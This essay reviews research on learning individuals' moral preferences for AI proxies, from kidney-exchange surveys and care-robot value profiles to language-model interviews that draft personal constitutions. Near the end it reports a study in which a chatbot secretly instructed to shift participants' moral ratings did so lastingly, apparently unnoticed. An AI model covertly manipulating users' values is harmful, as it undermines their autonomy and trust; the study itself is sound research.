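*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) describes an early use of the method by Freedman and four colleagues. In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, but several sets often tie. The team wanted to use ordinary people's moral views to break these ties.

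The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics of patients ought to count. The most popular answers were age, health problems related to behaviour, and other aspects of health. Then 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers pooled these comparisons and fitted one Bradley-Terry score for each patient. If the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.236, the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker 0.103, and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks 0.070.

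The formula predicts that about 91% of choices will favour the young light drinker over the young heavy drinker (1 / 1.103). It predicts that only about 60% will favour the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker (0.103 / 0.173), which means many people would choose the old light drinker. In a simulated exchange, an algorithm using these scores matched more of the high-scoring patients and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

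Freedman later criticised using one set of scores for everybody, because the algorithm would always prefer the light drinker even though some respondents did not. The revised algorithm draws new weights from the range found in the survey each time another patient and donor join. A public exchange needs a method like this to combine many people's moral standards. A proxy machine represents only its owner, so it can use weights fitted to her choices alone.

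### Rules or examples

In a 2019 project called WeBuildAI, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let people compare the two ways of modelling their own views. A food charity needed an algorithm to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients each wrote explicit rules for this decision by giving points to factors such as distance and poverty, and the researchers trained a second model on each person's pairwise comparisons. Each person then said which model represented their views better.

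Most of them chose the learned model. The group was small and made only one kind of decision, and a person may like a model that does not match her judgements very well. Still, an owner choosing between setting sliders and answering questions about cases might well feel that the questions captured her views better.

### The moral avatar

Misselhorn's proposed module for care robots would learn in this way. She calls the result a moral avatar, a representation or extension of its user's moral character. She set out the steps in an earlier design, *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019).

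Designers would begin by interviewing old people about which values matter to them in care. Misselhorn suggests sorting the answers with the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what people need to flourish, such as health, bodily integrity and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. She would also have ethicists discuss the answers with focus groups, because hardship can distort what people ask for. For example, an old man who thinks he is useless to society may say he needs very little.

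Next, the designers would write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, the robot might have to decide how soon and how obtrusively to intervene if the user hasn't moved for a while, or whether to monitor her health constantly and report it to a hospital. During a training phase, the user chooses between the options, and the robot infers her value profile, meaning which values she cherishes and how she ranks them. If she ranks autonomy high and doesn't worry much about her health, the robot will intervene less obtrusively in new situations. It keeps refining the profile as she rates its decisions, and she can override any of them.

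Misselhorn limits the design to people who are physically frail but mentally clear and who live at home. She would not use it in a care home or a self-driving car, where one user's values would affect many other people.

A follower of Kant might object that people exercise their moral autonomy, and show their dignity, by choosing and acting on moral principles themselves. Someone who leaves moral decisions to a robot would give up part of both. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only in situations where the user cannot. This is true when the user has fallen or is about to forget her medicine, but less clearly true of sending her blood pressure to the hospital, which she could decide for herself every evening.

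Misselhorn's other replies cover such cases better. Training the robot by working through scenarios is cumbersome, but she sees an advantage in it because the user has to exercise her moral capacities. A robot that learned by watching the user instead might violate her privacy before it found out that she valued it. The user can also overrule the robot, but only if she notices its decision, and she may not notice when it decides not to ring the doctor.

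The avatar also depends on her giving much the same answers in training as she would give later. Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere have tested whether people's answers are this consistent over time.

### The same case, ten times

Boerstler and colleagues invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half the questions. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make these repeated pairs harder to recognise.

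They measured response stability, the share of times a person gives her more frequent answer when she sees the same case repeatedly. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible stability is 50%.

Individuals' answers were about 99% stable when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, and less stable when people disagreed. In one case that split people almost evenly, one patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain twenty years but was obese, had no dependents and had waited only three years. Average stability in that case was 86%. In the larger study, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

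With an average stability of 86%, a single answer may not be the person's usual one, and a menu or a training phase may include each question only once. If a woman gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, a designer who repeats a question a week later will get a different answer 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

The best explanation the researchers found for people's inconsistent answers was that some cases were close calls. The closer two patients' scores were under the weights fitted to a person's own choices, the less stable that person's answers tended to be. This is a problem for a designer, because close calls also reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Slips of the finger don't explain much of the inconsistency. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of the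 repeated trials. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients:

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
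| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of an imaginary person who always follows one fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

In the table, people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the table understates the difference. Even the imaginary rule-follower's models differ on more than one pair in ten, because one session contains too few answers to establish the rule exactly. So only seven to nine percentage points of the disagreement between a real person's sessions can be attributed to the person. The comparison between different people also used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which should be more accurate than models trained on one.

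### How instability affects prediction

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar test with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, they analysed the 404 who had completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions were about two days apart. Each again had 60 pairs of patients, now described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

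The researchers then trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. They split people at the median on two measures of stability: how stable their answers were, and how well the models fitted to their different sessions agreed. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. For the less stable group, predictions also usually got worse the more questions had passed since training, even though the study lasted little more than a week.

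Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a case only 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time, and no other prediction based on the case alone would be more accurate. Also, because the researchers divided people at the median, "unstable" means only less stable than the typical participant.

Models of individuals can still be quite accurate overall. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, predicted 89% to 92% of individuals' choices in data from a Duke kidney survey. A single model for the whole group did nearly as well, probably because many random pairs contain one patient whom almost anyone would choose. Adding a measure of stability to the group model sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its accuracy, by less than one percentage point.

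Keswani and colleagues also asked people who had finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. An appendix compares these reports with each feature's importance in models fitted to the same people's choices. The gap between the two was largest among people with stable answers, who relied on few features but reported that more had mattered, much as Slovic and Lichtenstein's review of older studies would suggest. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them. But if the difference is real, the owners whose choices are easiest to predict may be among the worst at setting their own sliders.

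### What the fitted weights miss

A model can predict someone's choices without weighing things as she does. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans were asked to explain their choices in the kidney dilemma. Many said they gave the features different weights, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but they could say only which features counted more, not by how much.

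Half of them also did things that a fixed weight for each feature can't represent. For some, it mattered whether a patient had children but not how many. One explained that for one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Suppose that having any children is worth 2 points to this person. A model that must give every child the same weight might assign each one 0.7. It would then score a mother of four 2.1 points above a mother of one, although the person sees no difference between them. It would score a mother of one only 0.7 points above a childless woman, instead of 2.

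The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Some participants counted children only if they were young, and one gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. More flexible models can learn such patterns, but they need more answers.

Even a perfectly accurate weight would leave out the person's reason for it, as the slider for insects did. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because a drinker might not take care of the new kidney, and others because they thought people should answer for damaging their health. The model would give drinking the same negative weight for both groups, although they would disagree about a man who drank heavily for years but has now been sober for ten.

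Four of the 20 people changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, and then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that more information might change their minds. A survey of only their choices would not have recorded these changes and doubts.

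### People who would rather flip a coin

Most of these surveys force people to choose, so someone who finds two patients equally deserving has to pick one, and she may pick the other next time. Her response stability would be low, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that her underlying policy could be consistent, because she is indifferent each time.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models when both had the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin flip in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current, so newer ones may behave differently.

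The researchers then trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 cases from each person for training and 10 for testing. Training raised the share of answers the best model predicted from 45% to 66%, counting coin flips as answers. All four models learned to flip coins, but they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people were undecided, and most of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

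Part of the problem may be that the training pooled everyone's choices, so a model had no information about whose hesitation to imitate. But in a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues gave models a few examples of one person's choices, and the models still did not recover that person's preferences.

A morality menu could include an "undecided" option, and it would be useful to know when the owner had chosen it. The robot's response should then depend on who is affected. If the owner doesn't mind whether it vacuums the bedroom or the hall first, it can pick either. She may be just as indifferent between two kidney patients, but Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients themselves care which of them is chosen.

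### Change of mind or noise

Suppose the user of a moral avatar says in March that the robot should not come in to check on her when she hasn't moved for an hour, and says in April that it should. She may have changed her mind, perhaps because she fell in between. She may also have been tired in April, or never have cared much either way.

The robot could ask more often and look for a pattern. Someone who has changed her mind should give one answer up to a certain date and the other afterwards, while someone who is undecided should go back and forth. But if she answered six times by flipping a coin, 10 of the 64 possible sequences would contain exactly one switch, so she would appear to have changed her mind about 16% of the time. Asking more questions would make this mistake less likely, but she might get tired of answering them.

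Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether they were working out what they thought, in which case a machine should follow their later answers, or growing tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers would be the better guide. The least stable group went on using many features and kept changing the importance of each. Their choices alone don't show whether they had not yet formed a view or were judging each case on its own merits, as Dancy thinks people should.

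Some engineering methods give more weight to a person's latest choices, which is sensible if she has changed her mind. If she hasn't, it is sensible to use methods that try to stop random errors from affecting the model. In the wrong case, the first kind of method would let choices she made while tired one evening replace her considered view, and the second could dismiss a change of mind after a bad fall as an error.

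Averaging conflicting preferences is no safer. Suppose that in March the woman wanted the robot to check on her after ten minutes without movement, because she was afraid of lying helpless on the floor. By April it had woken her from so many naps that she wanted it to stay out unless she called. A robot that compromised between the two might come in after two hours, which would be too late to help much after a fall and would still interrupt a long nap.

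### Whether there is a settled view to find

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, raise a more basic objection to a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for software that would tell people what they ought to do, based on moral commitments they had entered beforehand. The software is meant to free its users from bias and inconsistency. Liu and colleagues reply that the proposal depends on each person having one stable set of values, whereas psychology shows that people construct their values as they need them, depending on the situation and the options available. So there is no moment when a user is free of bias and can enter her "true" values.

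They also think this variability is useful, because people have to respond to new and complicated social situations. A user's values may shift suddenly, for instance after watching the video of George Floyd's murder, or so gradually that she can't say when it happened. By the time she updates the software, she may have acted on advice that no longer reflected her values.

The kidney studies support this only in part. People gave almost the same answer every time when the choice was easy, and their usual answer most of the time when it was hard, so something fairly stable guided their answers. But the researchers kept the cases and the setting much the same, and Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when these change. The studies also lasted days or weeks, while a care robot may stay with its user for years, and people's answers could be much less stable over that time.

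If a person's judgements vary with the situation, a machine could in principle learn how they vary. Liu and colleagues say that a system able to do this in every situation might as well count as artificial general intelligence. A care robot has a narrower job. It would have to learn, for example, that its user wants more privacy when her son is visiting, and it could do that if someone had thought to include visitors in the scenarios.

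The designer still has to decide which answer the robot should follow. Boerstler and colleagues think that asking once may be enough when little is at stake or the preference is clear, but that important and difficult questions need to be asked again on different days. The robot could act on the answers that stay the same. When a case comes up where her answers changed, it could ask her what to do, if she is able to answer.

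The robot could also show the woman that her answers differ and ask why. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, because choices don't show what caused a change. Reasons can mislead too, since the people in the park fluently defended opinions they had never held. But if the woman says that she fell in the bathroom on Tuesday and lay there until the neighbour came, the robot has good grounds to follow her answer from April.

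## Standards drawn out in conversation with a language model

A robot that asks a woman why she has changed her mind about being checked on is briefly interviewing her. A language model can conduct a full interview, in which it asks what matters to her, tries out cases on her, and drafts her principles for her to correct. She doesn't have to adjust sliders or write the principles from scratch. The robot then follows the finished text.

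### From a first question to a finished text

Suppose the model first asks the woman what the robot should consider before it enters her bedroom. She replies that it should leave her alone. That rule doesn't reveal much about what she cares about, so the model asks what is good about being left alone. She says she hates being treated like an invalid. When the model asks about someone who gets this right, she describes a neighbour who knocks, waits, and talks about the crossword before asking about her hip.

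The conversation then turns to test cases. The robot should not come in if she has been lying on the sofa for an hour in the afternoon, but it should if the bathroom light has been on for an hour at three in the morning. The model drafts "Respect her privacy except in an emergency". She objects that the robot already treats her naps as emergencies. Under the corrected text, the robot must knock and wait for an answer, come straight in if she has spent more than half an hour in the bathroom at night, and never mention her health in front of her son. The text also includes her reason, that she doesn't want to be treated like an invalid, which may help the robot handle cases they didn't discuss.

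The woman mostly reacts to what the model shows her, so the model does much of the work of putting her standards into words. Researchers have tried most of these steps since 2023, though rarely all of them in one system.

### The first interviews

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Some participants got open questions, and others got yes-or-no questions or invented cases to judge. One participant accepted stealing to feed a family but objected to stealing to get back at the company that made the bread.

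The participants then judged new cases about bread, and GPT-4 used the interview to estimate how likely each person was to answer yes. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 if the person answered yes and 0.2 if the answer was no.

GPT-4 predicted people's answers better from an interview than with no information about them, but not significantly better than from a short paragraph they had written about their views without help. With only 20 to 30 people for each method, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for interviews. Interviews may still be worth having because people generally found them less mentally demanding than writing.

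The experiment also covered rules for valid email addresses. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk but then accepted one that ended in .edu, which shows why an interviewer should test a principle on cases.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to record what people care about as well as what they would choose. They adapt Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may look for one that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value.

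The 500 American participants each chose a difficult question that a user might put to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. GPT-4 asked them what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied. If they answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protected, or ask for a story from their own lives. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which they could edit until they were satisfied.

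A card is more definite than a single word such as "honesty", which becomes three different cards in one set of examples: matching one's claims to the evidence, choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand, and saying what feels true even when it is hard. The two daughters who told their robots to be "respectful" would probably have ended up with different cards, and their robots could then have treated their mothers differently.

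Ninety-seven percent of participants arrived at a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder". Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and voted on whether these people had become wiser. The votes linked 85 values into a "moral graph", which developers could use to train one model for everybody, and 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair place in it. So people accepted what GPT-4 wrote for them, but the study did not test whether a card would predict its owner's decisions.

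### Proposing reasons to the user

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 participants watch a blue figure collect apples in a small grid where other figures had orchards, and explain whether the blue figure was behaving respectfully. A language model suggested features that their judgements might be based on, along with others they might want to consider, and the participants replied.

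The model then looked through further scenes for the one it was least sure about. It calculated

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the model estimates a 55% chance that the user considers a scene respectful, its uncertainty is 1 − (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.9. For a scene at 95%, the uncertainty is only 0.1, so the model asks her about the first scene. This uses her time efficiently, but many of these scenes are probably close calls for her too, and in the kidney studies, people answered close calls least consistently.

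Finally, the participants judged 50 new scenes. Nine other people followed the same procedure with dilemmas for self-driving cars. Across the two studies, Blair and colleagues report accuracy 9–12% better than with a version in which people explained their judgements of examples but the model proposed nothing.

This result is hard to interpret because the participants judged the 50 new scenes after the conversation. The model's proposals may have drawn out what participants already meant by "respectful". The proposals may also have given participants a clearer idea of the word, which they then applied to the scenes. Either effect would improve the model's predictions, but in the second case the model would partly be predicting standards it had helped to form.

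### Whether an interview predicts a person's decisions

If a text captures a person's moral standards, a model that reads it should predict how that person will judge cases they haven't discussed. Su, Liu and Hu came closest to testing this in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026). A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions about different areas of their psychology, then three to five follow-up questions about what they had said, and wrote a summary of each person. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas adapted from research in moral and social psychology, none of which had a correct answer.

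Another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers:

| What the prediction was based on | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Her answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The model got about ten of the 25 dilemmas right with or without information about the person. The sample was small, but large enough to show that this information was unlikely to improve accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

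To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. It also searched the interviews for evidence about each of 17 dilemmas, without knowing anyone's answers. It found something relevant in about half of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. Where it found evidence, the person had chosen the option the evidence favoured 35% of the time. The most common answer matched the person's choice in 48% of the same cases.

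Telling an interviewer that family comes first doesn't reveal whether someone would lie to the police for her brother. The interviews did contain information about personality. With the follow-up questions included, the model identified people's self-reported types on the Myers-Briggs personality test 54% of the time, up from 33%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. They recommend short scenarios that resemble the later decisions, and questions about what people have done.

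The bread interviews support this advice, because their questions and test cases had the same subject and the answers did improve the predictions. The woman's privacy text has a similar advantage, since the model asked her about naps and bathrooms. If the robot had to decide whether to tell her sister about a fall, her text would probably help no more than the summaries in the table.

No published study seems to have had people correct and approve a statement of their principles and then checked whether it predicts their judgements some weeks later. Su and colleagues did not have participants correct the summary, and the models in the other prediction experiments worked from conversations rather than from an approved statement. A good test would compare the statement's predictions with those based on the majority's answer and on a paragraph each person wrote alone. It would also repeat some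 cases to allow for people's inconsistency.

### Principles from people's reasons

An interviewer can also ask a person for her reasons as she makes a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses such reasons to write a constitution for a language model. An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model guess the principles from choices alone.

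A model can easily guess wrong about why a person prefers one reply to another. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and a human rater prefers the longer one. The rater explains that the shorter reply, which asked the user to rephrase the problem in English, seemed dismissive, but a model might infer from the choice that people like detail.

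The new method has a language model turn each reason into a general principle. A program groups similar principles, and the model summarises the central ones in each group. Each summary then gets a score:

score = correct predictions of people's choices / (choices it applies to + 9)

A principle's score is the number of choices it predicts correctly divided by the number it applies to plus 9. One that predicts 90 of 100 choices scores 90/109, or 0.83, while one that predicts five of five scores 5/14, or 0.36. Adding 9 keeps out principles that did well by luck on a few cases, but it also penalises very important principles that rarely apply, such as one about suicide. Partly for this reason, Bell and colleagues took only half of their ten principles from people's reasons and the other half from a survey in which people had described how AI should behave in general.

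Fifty-one people compared the new constitution with one made by the older method. For their own use, 41 preferred the new one and 10 the old. Forty-three judged the new one more morally grounded, and 2 the old. The preference disappeared when another 50 people rated single principles without seeing either constitution. They were about equally willing to accept principles from both, and rated those from the old one slightly higher for fairness.

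Bell and colleagues infer that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. A simpler explanation may be that people who read a whole list can see what is missing from it. One participant preferred the new list because it was the only one that dealt with false or harmful information. The woman's interviewer should therefore show her the complete draft and ask what is missing, as well as whether she agrees with each line.

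The comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, because the new constitution also included the principles from the survey. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness as a reason for a preference favoured the new constitution, and people had raised these subjects far more often in the survey than in their reasons for choosing a reply. The general statements from the survey may therefore explain most of the preference for it. The method also produces one constitution for a whole population, which Bell and colleagues say people should discuss and ratify before anyone uses it. They did not compare it with any individual's later judgements.

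### The same list in different hands

Once a person has approved a list of her principles, a machine still needs a way to reach a decision from them. Suppose a robot must choose between two replies, and its owner's principles of honesty and brevity favour one while kindness favours the other. A program that counts the principles on each side picks the honest, brief reply. A program that follows whichever principle has best predicted her judgments so far may pick the kind one. A language model that reads the list weighs the principles in some way of its own.

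Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the choice of reply depends on how principles are applied, using lists of principles that models had derived from people's choices between chatbot replies. With the list held fixed, a language model and a simple majority vote of the principles picked the same reply 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Different language models applying the same principle agreed on which reply it favoured in 73% of cases, while a single model agreed with itself in 81%.

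When Clifford and colleagues also dropped weak principles and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where they had failed, the language model's agreement with the majority vote rose to 78%. Better wording therefore helps, but the rule still depends on both the list and the model that reads it. The principles mostly covered everyday preferences about chatbot replies, so the figures for moral cases could differ. Even so, a woman who approves her text should also check what her own robot would do with it in a dozen cases, and check again whenever the manufacturer replaces the model.

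### Ready-made constitutions with a dial

Some owners would rather choose a ready-made constitution than be interviewed. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, offer them a library that includes constitutions for vegans, for people who keep Jewish dietary law, and for schools. Users can also publish their own or copy and adapt someone else's. A separate program, the superego, checks an AI agent's planned actions before the agent takes them, and can allow, block or change them, or ask the user.

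The user also sets how strictly each constitution applies, from 1 for a gentle suggestion to 5 for an absolute mandate. This distinguishes someone who dislikes aubergine but would eat it at a group dinner from someone whose religion forbids pork. But each constitution has only one setting. A vegan who would never eat meat but doesn't much mind honey needs 5 for meat and 2 for honey, so she has to edit the constitution herself. The middle of the scale is also vague. If the only caterer free on Saturday cooks with butter, a vegan constitution set to 3 doesn't settle whether the agent may book him.

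Watson and colleagues put what they call a universal ethical floor under every user's choices. It is meant to stop overtly harmful, unethical or illegal results whatever the settings. MOBO, with its slider for threats, had no such limit. The floor protects other people, but it also keeps owners from encoding standards that conflict with it. Someone who thinks it right to break an unjust law, as Dancy's protester does, can't give the machine that standard, however carefully she words it.

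Watson and colleagues tested the system on sets of harmful requests. It reduced one measure of harmful output by up to 98.3%, and with the superego in place, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request in one set. These results are good evidence that the safety layer works, but no evidence that a constitution fits the person who picked it, since an agent that refused everything would have done equally well on that set.

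### Advisers and Socratic assistants

The software that Liu and colleagues criticised would use the same kind of conversation to advise a person, who would then make the decision herself. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. For example, a man who wants his paper cup recycled may not know which bin goes to a recycling plant. Many people also couldn't give the software precise moral instructions, so it would ask them what they consider right in various circumstances and work out rules from their answers.

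Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor that would give its user conditional advice, of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant". It could also rank the other options by how well they meet her standards. They argue that this would respect her autonomy and help her towards reflective equilibrium.

If software advises a person rather than acting as her proxy, she can ignore a recommendation she finds absurd. But she may also follow one without understanding it. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, imagine Flora, who is wondering whether to eat the chicken that her grandmother has lovingly grilled for her. Suppose Flora's own values imply that she should eat it. If she does so only because the software recommended it, and doesn't see that accepting the dish shows respect for her grandmother,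 her action may have less moral worth, and she will be no better at deciding next time.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose a Socratic assistant, which is meant to avoid this. As O'Neill and colleagues describe it, the user deliberates with the assistant, which tests her beliefs for factual, logical and ethical soundness. Flora might have to explain why fish matter less to her than cows. She would come away with reasons of her own but no settings file. However, a designer could hold such a conversation first and draft Flora's principles afterwards. The draft might then contain fewer opinions that she would have dropped as soon as she was questioned about them.

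All these systems accumulate a detailed record of someone's morals, and an hour of frank conversation reveals much more than nine slider positions. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a landlord might want to know whether a tenant respects property, and a fiancé might wonder what his partner thinks of occasional cheating.

### The influence of the questioner

The most serious objection to the interview is that the model may shape the answers it is supposed to record. It chooses the questions, the cases and the words of the draft, and even the order of the options can affect what a person decides. O'Neill and colleagues argue that designers' values enter any such system through choices like these, in ways no user could fully reconstruct. They doubt that a user could ever properly confirm that the system was serving her values rather than somebody else's.

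Her approval of the draft is weak protection, because the people in the park also approved their reversed answers, and a language model's draft is likely to be more fluent than anything she would have written herself. The model may also fill gaps with default assumptions. In Su's study, when GPT-5 had good evidence about a person and still reasoned to a wrong prediction, its reasoning tended to assume that she would follow the rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, though participants had often been more pragmatic. If a model drafted with the same assumptions, its users' constitutions would describe them as slightly better behaved than they are, and many users would probably not object.

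*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chatbot can change people's moral judgements when instructed to. The 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

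Among those who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation, and to 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people whose low ratings the chatbot tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they hadn't noticed the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it.

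The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same act again. The comparison acts started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the test would have been more convincing if the chatbot had pushed some ratings away from the middle.

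The evidence is more reassuring when the interviewer asks neutral questions and has no instructions to persuade. Li and colleagues compared people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph. About the same share of each group answered yes to each test question, so the interviews seem not to have pushed people in any one direction. They could still have made some people stricter and others more lenient, which would not show up in the averages. Five minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 was also a much milder influence than a long conversation with a model that people consult every day.

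Klingefjord and colleagues reply that it is harder to plant values in people when the interviewer asks about choices they have actually made. People know from experience what they paid attention to when they chose, and a stirring speech can't easily give them that knowledge. The researchers found that participants who had opened with slogans felt as well represented by the result as everyone else. This is evidence against the suspicion that the model forces people into views they resent, though it may still gently lead them into views they like.

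Every way of asking about people's values influences their answers, and even the label on a slider may change the value it is meant to measure. Designers should therefore compare an interview with the alternatives. They can reduce its influence by letting the woman being interviewed describe the problem in her own words first, and by having models from two different companies interview her on different days. If the rules drafted from one interview tell the robot to call her son after a fall, and those from the other tell it to ask her first, the difference may come from the models or from her. Either way, she can choose between the two rules before the robot has to act.
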